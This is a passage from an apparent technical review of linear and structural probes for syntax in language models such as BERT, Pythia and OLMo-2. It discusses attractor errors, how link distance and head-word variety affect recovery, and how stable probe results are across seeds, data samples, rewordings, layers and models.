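The running example has just one prepositional phrase, and people understand such sentences easily. But when Diego-Simón and colleagues tested the polar probe on this pattern, it produced more wrong trees than right ones. Its usual mistake was to link "moves" to both "mouse" and "cat".

That rules out the link between "mouse" and "cat". The probe also tended to miss the link between the preposition "by" and its noun "cat", a type of link it also predicted poorly in ordinary text. If both are missing, only three of the five true links remain, and the UUAS is 0.6.

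Scoring only the subject–verb link would miss this error, because the tree contains the correct link between "mouse" and "moves" even though it also attaches "cat" to the verb.

Nearness isn't the only influence on the outcome. The researchers compared attractors that match the subject in number with attractors that don't:

- The mouse by the **cat** moves.
- The mouse by the **cats** moves.

The polar probe recovered the subject more often when the attractor, the noun next to the verb, didn't match the verb in number, as with "cats" before "moves". The attractor is in the same position whether or not it matches, so a probe that used only position would do equally well in both cases. The hidden states evidently carry information about number that helps the probe. The probe made more errors when the verb was ungrammatical, as in "The mouse by the cat move", and when the sentence had additional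 prepositional phrases.

The problem was milder in BERT-large than in Mistral and Llama. One likely reason is that BERT uses context from both directions, so the hidden states for "mouse" and "moves" can both encode the link between them. Mistral and Llama use only preceding context, so only the hidden state for "moves", which comes after "mouse", can encode that link.

### Which links are hard?

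Diego-Simón and colleagues mostly pooled different kinds of link when they measured the effect of distance. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) calculated the share of links that probes recovered for each grammatical relation separately. They trained structural probes of rank 64 on the Penn Treebank, mainly with hidden states from BERT-base.

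The differences were large. The last column below gives the linear distance that covers 90% of a relation's links.

| Relation | Example | Recovery | 90% of links within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expression | "as well as" | among the best | 1 |
| Passive auxiliary | "was eaten" | among the best | 2 |
| Adjective and noun | "small mouse" | fairly good | 2 |
| Noun and its relative clause | "the mouse that moves" | fairly poor | 9 |
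| Coordinated words | "cats and mice" | fairly poor | 13 |
| Verb and adverbial clause | "she left because he shouted" | among the worst | 17 |

A relation's frequency doesn't explain this ranking. The training data contain 7,448 passive auxiliaries and 6,210 adverbial clauses, but the probe recovered the auxiliaries far better. It also tended to recover objects better than subjects.

To measure the effect of distance within a relation, Vigneaux and colleagues fitted the formula

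share recovered = *a* + *b* · ln(distance)

to each relation separately. They judged the fit by R², the proportion of the variation that a formula explains. The median R² for BERT-base was 0.777, so for most relations accuracy falls steeply over the first few words and then levels off.

Clauses that serve as the object of a verb are an important exception. In "I think he needs cookies", the link joins "think" and "needs". These links span the widest range of distances of any relation, but the probe recovered the long ones about as well as the short ones, which a simple preference for nearby words can't explain. One possible reason is that newspapers introduce most such clauses with a few verbs, above all "said", so the head is easy to recognise from a distance. If so, the probe avoids the distance bias here partly by relying on familiar words.

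### The variety of head words

The number of different words that can head a relation was the other main factor in the study. The usual measure of variety is entropy, which is high when many different words are about equally common. But entropy treats "think" and "believe" as being as different as "think" and "cook". Vigneaux and colleagues therefore used similarity-aware entropy, which counts similar words as partly the same:

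*H* = −Σₓ *p*(*x*) log₂ [Σᵧ *Z*(*x*, *y*) *p*(*y*)]

Here *p*(*x*) is the share of the relation's links that have *x* as their head. *Z*(*x*, *y*) is the similarity of the words *x* and *y*, from 0 for unrelated words to 1 for identical words. The researchers computed it from the angle between the words' fastText vectors.

Suppose four verbs each head a quarter of a relation's links. If every pair of different verbs has a similarity of 0, the sum in square brackets is 0.25 for each verb, and the entropy is 2 bits, the same as ordinary entropy. If every pair has a similarity of 0.8, the sum is 0.25 + 3 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.85, and the entropy is only 0.23 bits. The relation has four heads in both cases, but in the second they are almost interchangeable.

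They then fitted one formula to all 42 relations, giving more weight to relations with more links:

share recovered = 1.045 − 0.252 · *m* + 0.163 · *s* − 0.082 · *H*

where *m* is the average of the logarithm of distance and *s* is its standard deviation. With an R² of 0.736, these three numbers explain almost three quarters of the differences between relations. Doubling all of a relation's distances lowers the predicted share by about 0.17, and each additional bit of head variety lowers it by about 0.08. The positive effect of *s* seems odd at first. The researchers explain that, for a given average, a relation with a wide spread tends to have a few very long links and many short, easy ones.

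Vigneaux and colleagues got similar results when they measured similarity with BERT's own vectors instead of fastText. The variety of dependents had no significant effect. The researchers conjecture that models find a link by starting from the dependent and searching for its head, which would be harder when the possible heads are very different from each other.

The pattern also held for DeBERTa-v3-base, ModernBERT-base, GPT-2-base and GPT-J-6B. R² ranged from 0.609 to 0.746 across these four, and each of the three effects had the same direction as in BERT-base. However, the predictors come from the treebank, so they are identical for all five models. The models would therefore show the same agreement if the real cause were some other property of the 42 relations that correlated with head variety.

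Vigneaux and colleagues take the effect of head variety as evidence of a limit on how abstractly models represent syntax. If a model represented "object of a verb" as one general relation, it shouldn't matter which verbs are involved. But the probe has to fit a single linear map to all verbs from a limited number of examples, and varied heads could make that harder even if the model's representation were fully general. The finding is therefore stronger evidence about what a linear probe can recover than about how models represent grammar.

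### A model trained on shuffled sentences

A model that has learned from shuffled sentences has had no chance to pick up normal word order, though it can still learn which words tend to occur together. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, trained a version of RoBERTa in this way, moving every word of every sentence to a new position. Vigneaux and colleagues repeated their analysis on it as a control:

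| | BERT-base | Shuffled RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Best UUAS | 0.815 | 0.093 |
| Median R² for the effect of distance within relations | 0.777 | 0.102 |
| R² over all 42 relations | 0.736 | 0.195 |
| Effect of average log distance | −0.252 | −0.002 |
| Effect of its spread | +0.163 | −0.060 |
| Effect of head variety | −0.082 | +0.014 |

They conclude that the effects of distance and variety come from neither the score nor the treebank, since effects from either source would have persisted with a different model.

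The UUAS of 0.093 is suspiciously low, though. In a random tree over *n* words, each pair has a 2/*n* chance of being linked, so a random guess finds about 0.1 of the links in a 20-word sentence, which is about as well as the probe did. On the same treebank, Hewitt and Manning got 0.268 from word vectors with no context or position, and 0.489 by linking adjacent words.

A model trained on shuffled text should manage at least some of this, because it still has information about position. In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) trained a linear regression on the last layer of the same shuffled model to predict each word's position in normal sentences. R² was 0.60, compared with 0.68 for the ordinary model and 0.03 for a model without position input.

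They trace some of this to the shuffling procedure. The words were shuffled before the model's tokenizer split them, so the pieces of a long word stayed together in order. In short sentences, some words also ended up beside their original neighbours by chance. The model could therefore learn that adjacent tokens often belong together. When Ravishankar and colleagues trained a head-word probe on the shuffled-text model, it consistently came closest to the ordinary model on links between neighbouring words.

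Sinha and colleagues used probes that resemble a parser and also recovered many links from the shuffled model. The table gives the percentage of words in the Penn Treebank for which their linear probe found the correct head. The last column shows how often each model, without a probe, gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one in sentences with a noun between subject and verb (chance is 50%).

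| Training text | Heads found by the probe | Correct verb form |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 66.5 | 91.2 |
| Shuffled, but with chunks of four words intact | 66.5 | 66.9 |
| Shuffled word by word | 57.2 | 59.0 |
| Random words, drawn by frequency | 57.3 | 65.4 |

The shuffled model scored 57.2, but a model trained on random words, which never saw a real sentence, did equally well. The score therefore doesn't show that the shuffled model learned syntax. A score that high seems to come from the probe's own training, together with information about word identity and position.

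It does show that the shuffled model's hidden states contain enough information to do much better than guessing. The near-random result in the control may come from a technical problem, such as the probe failing to train well on this model, or from a mismatch between the model's hidden states and this kind of probe. Either way, the control is weak, because distance and head variety can't have much effect on a probe's accuracy when its trees are close to random, whatever causes those effects in BERT.

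The probe found as many heads with the model trained on chunks of four words as with the ordinary model, but the chunk-trained model was 24 points worse at choosing verb forms. A probe can therefore score well on links even when the model has lost much of its grammatical ability, perhaps because most links are short enough to fit inside a chunk.

### Why do probes favour nearby words?

Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several reasons for the errors they found, one of which is that most links in the training data are short. Neighbouring words are the most common kind of linked pair in the web treebank, so a map that places neighbours close together will do well on most sentences, even if it gets "The mouse by the cat moves" wrong. The loss covers all pairs of words, not just linked ones, but this hardly helps, since words that are close in the sentence also tend to be close in the tree.

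This explanation fits the steep fall in accuracy over the first few words. But it can't be complete, because all three models used the same training sentences and kinds of probe, yet BERT-large did better with attractors. Any bias in the data must interact with differences between the models.

Alternatively, the models may encode trees in a form that a linear map distorts. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* mentions a hyperbolic probe that recovers trees from BERT better than the linear one. In hyperbolic space, volume grows very quickly with distance from the centre, much as the number of branches in a tree can grow with depth. This might help the probe recover deep links, where the linear probes were weak.

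But a better overall score doesn't show that the linear map caused the attractor errors. The RBF probe of White and colleagues also scored higher than a linear one, although a linear map could have produced the same trees. To support this explanation, a non-linear probe would have to do better specifically on long links and attractors, without doing equally well on random labels.

The models may also fail to encode some links. BERT's advantage is consistent with this, because left-to-right models compute the subject's hidden state without the words that follow it. But the ordinary RoBERTa in Sinha and colleagues' experiment chose the right verb form 91.2% of the time despite the intervening nouns, so it must have encoded the subject's number in most cases. Encoding number doesn't require a full tree, or even an explicit link between subject and verb, but the result makes it unlikely that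 the relevant information is usually missing.

Bias in the training data seems the best-supported of the three explanations and the easiest to test. Diego-Simón and colleagues propose training probes on controlled sentences with more long and deep links. If a linear probe trained this way could handle attractors in patterns absent from its training data, the hidden states must already have contained the structure in linear form. If it still failed, a non-linear probe trained on the same sentences could help separate the other two explanations, though its success would need a control for what the probe itself had learned.

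## How far do results move when seeds, data, wording or models change?

A probing result depends on choices that have nothing to do with syntax, such as a random seed or the sample of sentences in the test set. To find out how stable the result is, researchers vary one choice and keep the others fixed:

| What changes | What stays fixed | What researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| The probe's seed | Language model, layer, sentences | Spread of scores, agreement between trees |
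| The sample of sentences | Language model, layer, probe design | Spread of scores |
| The wording of test sentences | Language model, trained probe, correct trees | Drop in score |
| The layer | Language model, sentences, probe design | Score at each layer |
| The language model's seed | Model design, training text, probe design and data | Spread of scores, with a new probe for each model |

Scores should differ between layers, because layers compute different things. Ideally, the other four changes should not affect the scores. Retraining the language model is the most demanding test of stability. With a new seed, each number in a hidden state represents something different, so the old probe no longer works and the researcher has to train a new one. Some of the variation in scores between models therefore comes from differences between probes.

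### Equal scores from different maps

A stable score doesn't guarantee a stable solution because, as noted earlier, rotating a structural probe's output changes its map but not its distances. In the three-number example, the difference between "mouse" and "moves" was (0.8, −0.6, 8.0). Here are two maps that both ignore the third number:

| Map | First row | Second row | Mapped difference | Squared length |
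|---|---|---|---|---|
| *B* | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0.8, −0.6) | 1 |
| *RB* | (0, −1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 |

The second map is the first followed by a quarter turn, *R*. The two maps have no non-zero entry in the same place. For any rotation, *R*ᵀ*R* is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, so for any difference *v*

‖*RBv*‖² = *v*ᵀ*B*ᵀ*R*ᵀ*RBv* = *v*ᵀ*B*ᵀ*Bv* = ‖*Bv*‖²

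The distances depend on *B* only through *B*ᵀ*B*, which is the same for both maps, so comparing *B*ᵀ*B* is better than comparing *B*. This can still exaggerate the differences between probes, because doubling *B*ᵀ*B* doubles every distance without changing the trees, and because two probes may differ only along directions in which hidden states hardly vary. Comparing the predicted trees avoids both problems.

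Two probes can also produce different trees with the same UUAS. In "The mouse by the cat moves", one probe might link "moves" to "cat" instead of "mouse", and another might link "by" to the second "the" instead of "cat". Both have a UUAS of 0.8, but they share only three of their five links. Researchers can't detect this disagreement from the average UUAS over several seeds alone.

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, found that probe scores can be stable while the directions the probes use keep changing. They retrained Pythia, a family of small open language models, and saved checkpoints throughout training. They trained linear probes at successive checkpoints and measured the angle between the sets of directions that each probe and the next one used. The angle is 0° if both sets span the same space, even if one probe's output is rotated within that space. Most probe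 scores levelled off around step 10,000 of 143,000, but the angle was still about 20° at the end. Some of that may come from training a new probe each time.

In the other example, models of the same size with different seeds had similar accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but their answers agreed only moderately. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.5.

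### Retraining the probe

Syntactic probes usually score almost the same when researchers retrain them with new seeds. In *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023) used a probe made of two linear maps, one for distances between words and one for types of link. Across seeds, the standard deviation in the percentage of words assigned the correct head never exceeded 0.35 points. Limisiewicz and Mareček's orthogonal probe gave similarly close scores over six runs.

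*Holmes* (Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, 2024) tested 59 language models on 208 English probing datasets and trained each probe with five seeds. The standard deviation across seeds averaged 0.02, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score. That average also covers datasets on meaning, reasoning and discourse, some of them small or very hard, so it isn't an estimate for syntax alone.

Few studies retrain a syntactic probe more than five or six times, and even fewer use repeated random splits of a treebank. Vigneaux and colleagues, for example, acknowledge that they trained only one probe for each point in the model where they took hidden states. For a check with many seeds, we have to look outside syntax. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) repeated its probes of Othello-GPT, a model of the board game Othello, with 100 seeds. The error rates of its linear probes had standard deviations of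 at most 0.09 percentage points.

A few runs give only a rough estimate of how much scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from half to six times the one observed in three runs. With 100 runs, the range narrows to between 0.88 and 1.16 times the observed value.

Even a small spread in results can reverse a close comparison. Voita and Titov's ranking of two ELMo layers by accuracy, described earlier, changed with the seed.

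### Sampling error

A new seed leaves the test sentences as they were. A probe can therefore score 90% under every seed and still owe part of that to an easy set of sentences. If a probe's true accuracy is *p* and the test has *n* independent items, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The standard error of a 90% accuracy measured on 48 items is √(0.9 × 0.1/48) = 0.043, or about 4 points. Two standard errors either way give a range from 81% to 99%, so a test of this size can't distinguish a mediocre probe from an excellent one. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 900 items. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) includes a 48-item test, and a check with three probe seeds there gave standard deviations of up to 6.4 points.

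Treebanks have thousands of links, but links in the same sentence aren't independent. If a probe wrongly links "cat" to "moves", for instance, the spanning tree has to leave out one of the correct links. A better way to estimate the uncertainty in UUAS is to bootstrap whole sentences. The researcher draws sentences at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, until the sample is as large as the original, then recalculates the UUAS. The spread of scores across thousands of such samples shows how much the result depends on the choice of test sentences. Including the effect of the training sentences would require resampling those too and retraining the probe each time.

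Probes tend to score higher when they have more training data. Arps and colleagues cite an earlier study of 13 languages in which treebank size and probe score had a rank correlation of 0.50. Differences in score between languages therefore partly reflect differences in treebank size.

Rankings of language models seem less sensitive. When Waldis and colleagues trained their probes on only 1/32 of the examples, they estimated with 95% confidence that a model's rank would change by no more than about 1.5 places.

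### Picking the best layer

Researchers often train a probe on every layer and report the highest score. This inflates the result, because the winning layer is likely to be one that had good luck with the test items. Suppose that every layer of a model has a true accuracy of exactly 90%. The expected highest score then depends on how many layers compete and how large the test is:

| Layers with independent errors | 48 test items | 4,800 test items |
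|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 4 | 94.2% | 90.4% |
| 24 | 97.4% | 90.8% |

With 24 layers and 48 items, the reported score is more than seven points too high on average, even though no layer is better than any other. Real layers share many errors because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states and the probes are tested on the same items. The inflation for a real 24-layer model may therefore be closer to that in the four-layer row. Trying several probe designs or ways of combining hidden states inflates the score further.

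Training with more seeds doesn't remove this bias if the test items stay the same. The remedy is to choose the layer on a validation set and report its score on a separate test set, or to report all layers.

A curve over all layers also shows how much the choice of layer matters. In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, the scores for all 13 models rose to a plateau in the middle layers and fell moderately towards the output. It is fairly safe to claim that syntax is easiest to recover somewhere in the middle of such a model, but claiming that layer 16 beats layer 15 needs much more evidence.

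### Rewording sentences

The most alarming results on stability come from La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile*. They trained probes on BERT, RoBERTa, and two sets of word vectors that ignore context, GloVe and Word2Vec, using six English corpora. They then replaced a few words in each test sentence and measured how much the scores fell:

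1. Replace up to a fixed number of random words with synonyms from WordNet.
2. Do this several times, and look for a version that changes many words but alters an automatic parse of the sentence as little as possible.
3. Produce several rewordings in this way, and record the largest drop that any of them causes.
4. Average these worst-case drops over all sentences.

Replacements chosen by GPT-2, included for comparison, disturbed the syntax more. The table shows the average drops, in percentage points, when up to two words were replaced.

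| Source of vectors | UUAS, synonyms | UUAS, GPT-2's words | Finding the root, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 24 | 26 | 44 |
| Word2Vec | 11 | 12 | 53 |
| BERT, last layer | 16 | 18 | 50 |
| BERT, ninth from last | 28 | 30 | 61 |
| RoBERTa, last layer | 18 | 20 | 53 |
| RoBERTa, ninth from last | 21 | 24 | 52 |

The drops in UUAS also varied a lot between corpora, with standard deviations of 8 to 13 points for synonyms. La Malfa and colleagues report that UUAS fell by more than half for every model when they replaced up to three words. They conclude that syntactic representations are brittle, and that those of BERT and RoBERTa are no more robust than context-free word vectors.

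These are worst-case figures, which exaggerate the typical effect just as picking the best layer exaggerates accuracy. If each rewording has a 10% chance of ruining a sentence's tree, the worst of ten independent rewordings has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of ruining it.

Some of the synonyms also changed the syntax. One rewording replaced the verb "work" in "Drs. Ali work wonders" with "oeuvre", a synonym only of the noun. But this probably isn't the main cause of the drops, because GPT-2's replacements damaged the syntax more, yet lowered UUAS by only one to three points more than the synonyms did.

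A more serious problem is the probe, a neural network with three layers and around ten million parameters. With GloVe or Word2Vec, replacing one word does not change the vectors of the other words. Yet La Malfa and colleagues report that after a single replacement, part-of-speech accuracy fell to chance for every source of vectors. That is possible only if the probe combines several words to tag each one, so much of the fragility in this case must come from the probe.

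The scores on the original sentences also suggest that much of the performance came from the probe rather than the embeddings. GloVe and Word2Vec scored only slightly lower than BERT and RoBERTa, whereas Hewitt and Manning's linear probe did far worse with context-free vectors than with BERT. La Malfa and colleagues also ran linear probes, but their paper reports the results of the non-linear ones.

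Arps and colleagues obtained much smaller drops with a linear probe, although they replaced content words throughout each sentence. They chose replacements by grammatical context, much as *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* did, but added rules for each language to fix details such as the choice between "a" and "an". Annotators judged 78% of the English sentences they checked to be grammatical, along with 73% of the German and 87% of the French.

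The researchers trained the probes on ordinary text, using hidden states from multilingual BERT and mGPT, a multilingual model that processes text from left to right. The table shows the percentage of words the probes assigned the correct head.

| Language | BERT, original text | Drop | mGPT, original text | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 63.1 | 7.3 | 59.5 | 12.6 |
| English | 74.2 | 3.8 | 58.9 | 5.5 |
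| French | 76.0 | 4.4 | 69.6 | 6.2 |
| German | 84.4 | 3.4 | 84.2 | 6.8 |
| Russian | 75.4 | 3.2 | 75.6 | 5.4 |

Even the smallest drop is about nine times the largest standard deviation between seeds, so the probes depend partly on which words a sentence contains. But they keep most of their score, so the evidence suggests that ordinary rewordings cause a modest loss. Rewordings found by a determined search can do far more harm, but La Malfa and colleagues' results don't show how much of that harm comes from the language model.

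### Retraining the language model

Training a language model several times is expensive, so most probing studies use only one training run of each model. *PolyPythias* added 45 training runs to the five that already existed, giving ten seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed determined both the starting weights and the order of the training text.

Van der Wal and colleagues probed these models for dependencies, parts of speech, coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing), named entities, semantic tags, sentiment and topic. Each probe received a weighted average of all layers, with learned weights, so nobody had to pick a layer. They found that the models' linguistic representations remained similar across seeds. Probe scores began to improve around step 1,000, rose quickly until about step 10,000 and then mostly stayed level, except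 in the smaller models.

Probe scores also changed similarly during training across model sizes, with an average correlation of 0.99. That figure pools all tasks and checkpoints, so it is high partly because every model starts untrained and then improves.

This is good evidence that a probe's score doesn't depend much on which copy of the model is used. It is weaker evidence about trees, because these probes only assign a class to each word. A dependency probe of this kind can predict the type of a word's link without identifying the word at the other end.

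Two of the ten training runs at 410 million parameters had sudden loss spikes and ended with unusually low accuracy on standard benchmarks. At that rate, a researcher who trained only one model of that size would have a one in five chance of getting such a run.

Models with similar probe scores can also differ in their predictions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of Pythia models trained from five seeds. The models became more alike while they were learning how common each word is, then diverged between steps 256 and 2,000 as they began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly converged again, but the smallest ended up about as different from one another as they had started. Predictions of function words, such as determiners and prepositions, agreed more across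 seeds than predictions of nouns, verbs and adjectives.

Retraining with a different seed can reverse the sign of a small effect on grammar scores. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether a language model benefits from first training on artificial sequences. Across three seeds of one configuration, the effect on BLiMP, the benchmark of minimal pairs, ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. The ordinary comparison models differed from one another by 1.6 points.

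However, a small spread can also occur when models are guessing. *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Word Prediction Models* (2020) retrained older recurrent models with five seeds and tested whether they preferred the correct verb form. The results varied little in easy sentences and more in several harder constructions. But they also varied little in one of the hardest, where a relative clause with its own subject separates the main subject from its verb. The models were probably guessing in that construction under every seed.

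### Changing to a different model

Much of what researchers know about probing comes from BERT. Waldis and colleagues reviewed 274 probing studies and found that 72% of the tasks had been tried on that model. Part of speech, the most popular task, had been tried on only 23% of the models.

In their own benchmark, results varied with the type of model. Among models with up to 220 million parameters, encoders (which read text in both directions, like BERT) won 52% of their comparisons with other models on average, while decoders (which read left to right, like GPT-2) won 21%. The gap was widest for syntax and morphology (the structure of words).

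Waldis and colleagues also found that part-of-speech accuracy for the 20 most common words was higher and varied less in BERT and RoBERTa than in GPT-2. Even Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters did not match BERT and RoBERTa. The researchers suggest that a decoder represents a word like "the" very differently at the beginning of a sentence, where it has almost no context, than in the middle.

Instruction tuning also changes the results. It raised models' win rate on syntax by 5% on average, but the effect ranged from −4% to +15% depending on the model.

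*Holmes* uses only the last layer of each model, which may put decoders at a disadvantage because that layer is used to predict the next word. Arps and colleagues used middle layers, and multilingual BERT still beat mGPT at finding heads in four of five languages. Its lead ranged from 15 points in English to 0.2 in German, while mGPT was slightly ahead in Russian. mGPT's training data put particular weight on Russian and related languages, so comparing two such models also involves comparing their training data.

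## Is structure harder to read stably than words and associations?

A probe's score can change with the seed, the sample and the wording, and it might change more for structural properties than for lexical or associative ones. If so, a probe for subjects and verbs would give less repeatable results than a probe for nouns or for sentiment. This hypothesis is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because the relevant studies either tested the two kinds of property in different ways or measured something other than stability.

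### Reasons to expect it

A syntactic probe needs two hidden states to link "mouse" to "moves", and a disturbance in either can break the link. Adding independent noise with variance σ² to every number in both states gives each number in their difference a noise variance of 2σ². A sentiment probe can often rely on the hidden state of one word, such as "terrible".

Some kinds of link are also rare, and links between distant words vary widely, so a probe has few similar examples of either to learn from. Its score on these links then depends heavily on which sentences happen to be in the training and test sets.

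Finally, a probe must get many links right to recover a whole tree. A 20-word sentence has 19 links. If a probe gets each link right independently with probability 0.95, it gets the whole tree right 38% of the time (0.95¹⁹). At 0.93, it does so only 25% of the time, so a drop of two percentage points per link reduces the number of perfect trees by about a third.

This last argument applies only to scores for whole trees. UUAS averages over links, so it would fall from 95 to 93, just as a word-level score would. Errors in word labels also compound over a sentence. If its errors are independent, a probe that tags 97% of words correctly gets every tag right in only 54% of 20-word sentences. Errors in the same tree, as noted earlier, are not independent. For a given average, perfect trees are therefore more common than this kind of calculation suggests, but UUAS also varies more from sentence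 to sentence.

### When probes become accurate

Reblitz-Richardson compared structural and other properties during the early training of OLMo-2 1B, an open language model with 16 layers. Reblitz-Richardson trained linear probes on all layers to tell apart the two sides of minimal pairs, and did this at 37 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps from 0 to 36,000.

The sets for sentiment, syntax and "compositional" moral meaning are the ones described at the start. The compositional set has pairs such as lying to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother. A fourth set tests for morally loaded words, as in "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Each set has 200 to 240 pairs. The onset is the first checkpoint at which accuracy, averaged over the layers, reached 70%.

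| Property | Onset (step) | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Accuracy from word counts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words | 1,000 | 96.0% | 86% |
| Sentiment | 2,000 | 97.6% | 80% |
| Compositional moral meaning | 5,000 | 76.9% | 63% |
| Syntax | 6,000 | 77.4% | 59% |

Syntax came last, but this does not show that it is unstable, since a model can learn something late and then represent it very consistently. The order of onsets also matches the last column exactly. The better a classifier could do from word counts alone, the earlier the probe succeeded, so Reblitz-Richardson warns against reading much into the order.

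The order of the last two rows is especially doubtful. The onset for compositional meaning was 4,000 steps with two seeds and 7,000 with two others. The seed changed the data split as well as the probe. The onset for syntax comes from a single seed and falls within that range.

The threshold probably exaggerates the instability suggested by the 3,000-step spread. Accuracy on moral words and sentiment rose sharply within about 1,000 steps, while on the other two sets it rose slowly and levelled off not far above 70%. If an unlucky split of the data lowers measured accuracy by three points, the onset is delayed by 150 steps when accuracy is rising by 20 points per 1,000 steps, but by 1,500 steps when it is rising by two points per 1,000.

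The syntax probe was also at a disadvantage because averaging the hidden states over a sentence discards word order. If two paired sentences differ only in word order, their averages differ only because the model adjusts each word's vector to its position and context. The set also mixes sentences with misplaced words, wrong agreement and misplaced auxiliaries, and a linear probe has to separate all of them from correct sentences along a single direction.

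Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Syntax Specialization Emerges in Language Models*, give some reason to take this handicap seriously. They also averaged over the sentence, and took the difference between the grammatical and the ungrammatical vector in each BLiMP pair. Their syntactic sensitivity index for a type of error is

(average cosine between differences of the same type) − (average cosine between differences of different types)

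The index rose significantly during training, so the models came to represent different errors in different directions. Ordinary classifiers did not perform significantly better on the fully trained model than on the untrained one. A classifier for grammatical sentences can therefore fail to detect something a model has learned, even when another measure detects it.

### Critical noise

Reblitz-Richardson also proposed a measure that is closer to stability, critical noise, which works as follows:

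1. Train a probe on ordinary hidden states.
2. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to the hidden states of the test sentences.
3. Test the same probe again with σ at 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10. (Some runs added 30 and 100.)
4. Record the lowest σ at which accuracy is below 60%, where guessing would give 50%. If accuracy never falls that far, record the highest σ.

In symbols, for a probe *f* and hidden states *h*,

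σ* = min {σ : accuracy of *f* on *h* + ε is below 0.6}, with ε drawn from *N*(0, σ²*I*)

A linear probe divides the space of hidden states with a flat boundary. If every test sentence is on the correct side at distance *m* from the boundary, accuracy under noise is Φ(*m*/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Accuracy falls to 60% when σ is about 4*m*. Two probes with perfect accuracy can therefore have very different critical noise, and a probe's critical noise can keep changing after its accuracy has levelled off.

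However, critical noise also depends on how large the numbers in the hidden states are. Multiplying them all by eight multiplies every distance to the boundary, and therefore the critical noise, by eight without changing the arrangement. In OLMo-2 1B, the typical size of these numbers grew about eightfold, from 0.13 in the early layers to 1.0 in the late ones. Late layers therefore looked far more robust, with 7.1 times the critical noise of the early layers at step 36,000.

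Reblitz-Richardson corrected for this by rescaling every layer to the same typical size and retraining the probes. The ratio between late and early layers then stayed between 1.8 and 3.1 throughout training. The correction also removed most of the change over time. These are the averages over all layers for morally loaded words:

| Critical noise | Step 4,000 | Step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 18.3 | 4.7 |
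| Rescaled | 13.8 | 15.0 |

The rescaled figures show no large increase in the representation's fragility while accuracy stayed near 95%, although the raw figures suggest one.

Raw values are safer for comparisons within one layer, but even there the scale can differ between models. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned copies of an early checkpoint on moral tales, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and on text without a moral theme. Probe accuracy was 74% or 75% for all three. The copy trained on repeated statements had the lowest critical noise, at 5.63 compared with 7.38 for the copy trained on tales. It also had smaller activations, and in a finer analysis scale accounted for about two thirds of the gap. The rest was only just distinguishable from zero.

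None of this measures how fragile syntax is. Reblitz-Richardson ran the noise test only on the two moral datasets and left linguistic properties as an open question.

The compositional set is the nearest substitute, since its labels depend on several words. Its rescaled critical noise reached 5.9, well below the 15.0 for morally loaded words. But its probe was also less accurate to begin with, and a probe that starts closer to 60% needs less noise to fall below it. Suppose that two probes have an accuracy *a* of 95% and 77%, and that every sentence, right or wrong, is at distance 1 from the boundary. Accuracy under noise is then

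*a* · Φ(1/σ) + (1 − *a*) · (1 − Φ(1/σ))

This reaches 60% at σ = 3.5 for the more accurate probe and at σ = 2.1 for the other. Because the test uses only a few values of σ, its results would be 10 and 3. Lower accuracy alone could therefore produce a gap as wide as the one observed.

Another result from the compositional set counts against the hypothesis. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on three of the set's four sentence types and tested them on the fourth, which shared almost none of the words that distinguished the pairs. In the finished model, the probes averaged 85%, compared with 60% for a classifier using word counts. Early in the model's training, the probes' average reached about 82% by step 9,000 and stayed there until step 36,000. Once the model has learned a property that depends on several words, probes can thus read it quite steadily.

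### Do seeds affect syntax more?

Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*, come closer to testing stability itself. They probed BERT models with five seeds for nine properties, at 58 points over two million training steps. The properties reached their final level at different times:

| Property | Progress of the probe's score |
|---|---|
| Part of speech, topic | over 90% of the final score within about 10,000 steps |
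| Dependencies, coreference | the same level at around 100,000 steps |
| Named entities | still improving after 100,000 steps |
| Sentiment | early gains, then another rise after 100,000 steps |

Probes succeeded on part of speech before dependencies, as one would expect if words are easier to read than structure. But results for sentiment, the standard associative property, were still improving after those for dependencies had levelled off. In OLMo-2, by contrast, probes had succeeded on sentiment well before syntax. The order in which probes succeed evidently depends on the model, the dataset and the threshold.

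Seeds made little difference to the scores. The researchers single out semantic tags as more variable and attribute this to the task's many small classes. Dependencies don't stand out as unstable.

The probes' directions were a different matter. At the same training step, probes for models with different seeds were more than 80° apart, where 90° means that they have nothing in common. Duan and colleagues found a similar contrast for syntax in GPT-2. Across three seeds, their index rose and fell over the layers in almost the same way, with an average correlation of 0.98. Yet when they compared two of these models, the neurons most sensitive to syntax overlapped by only 1.5%. (They also describe the models as converging after 16 million tokens of training, but the statistics they report show greater divergence in the later phase.)

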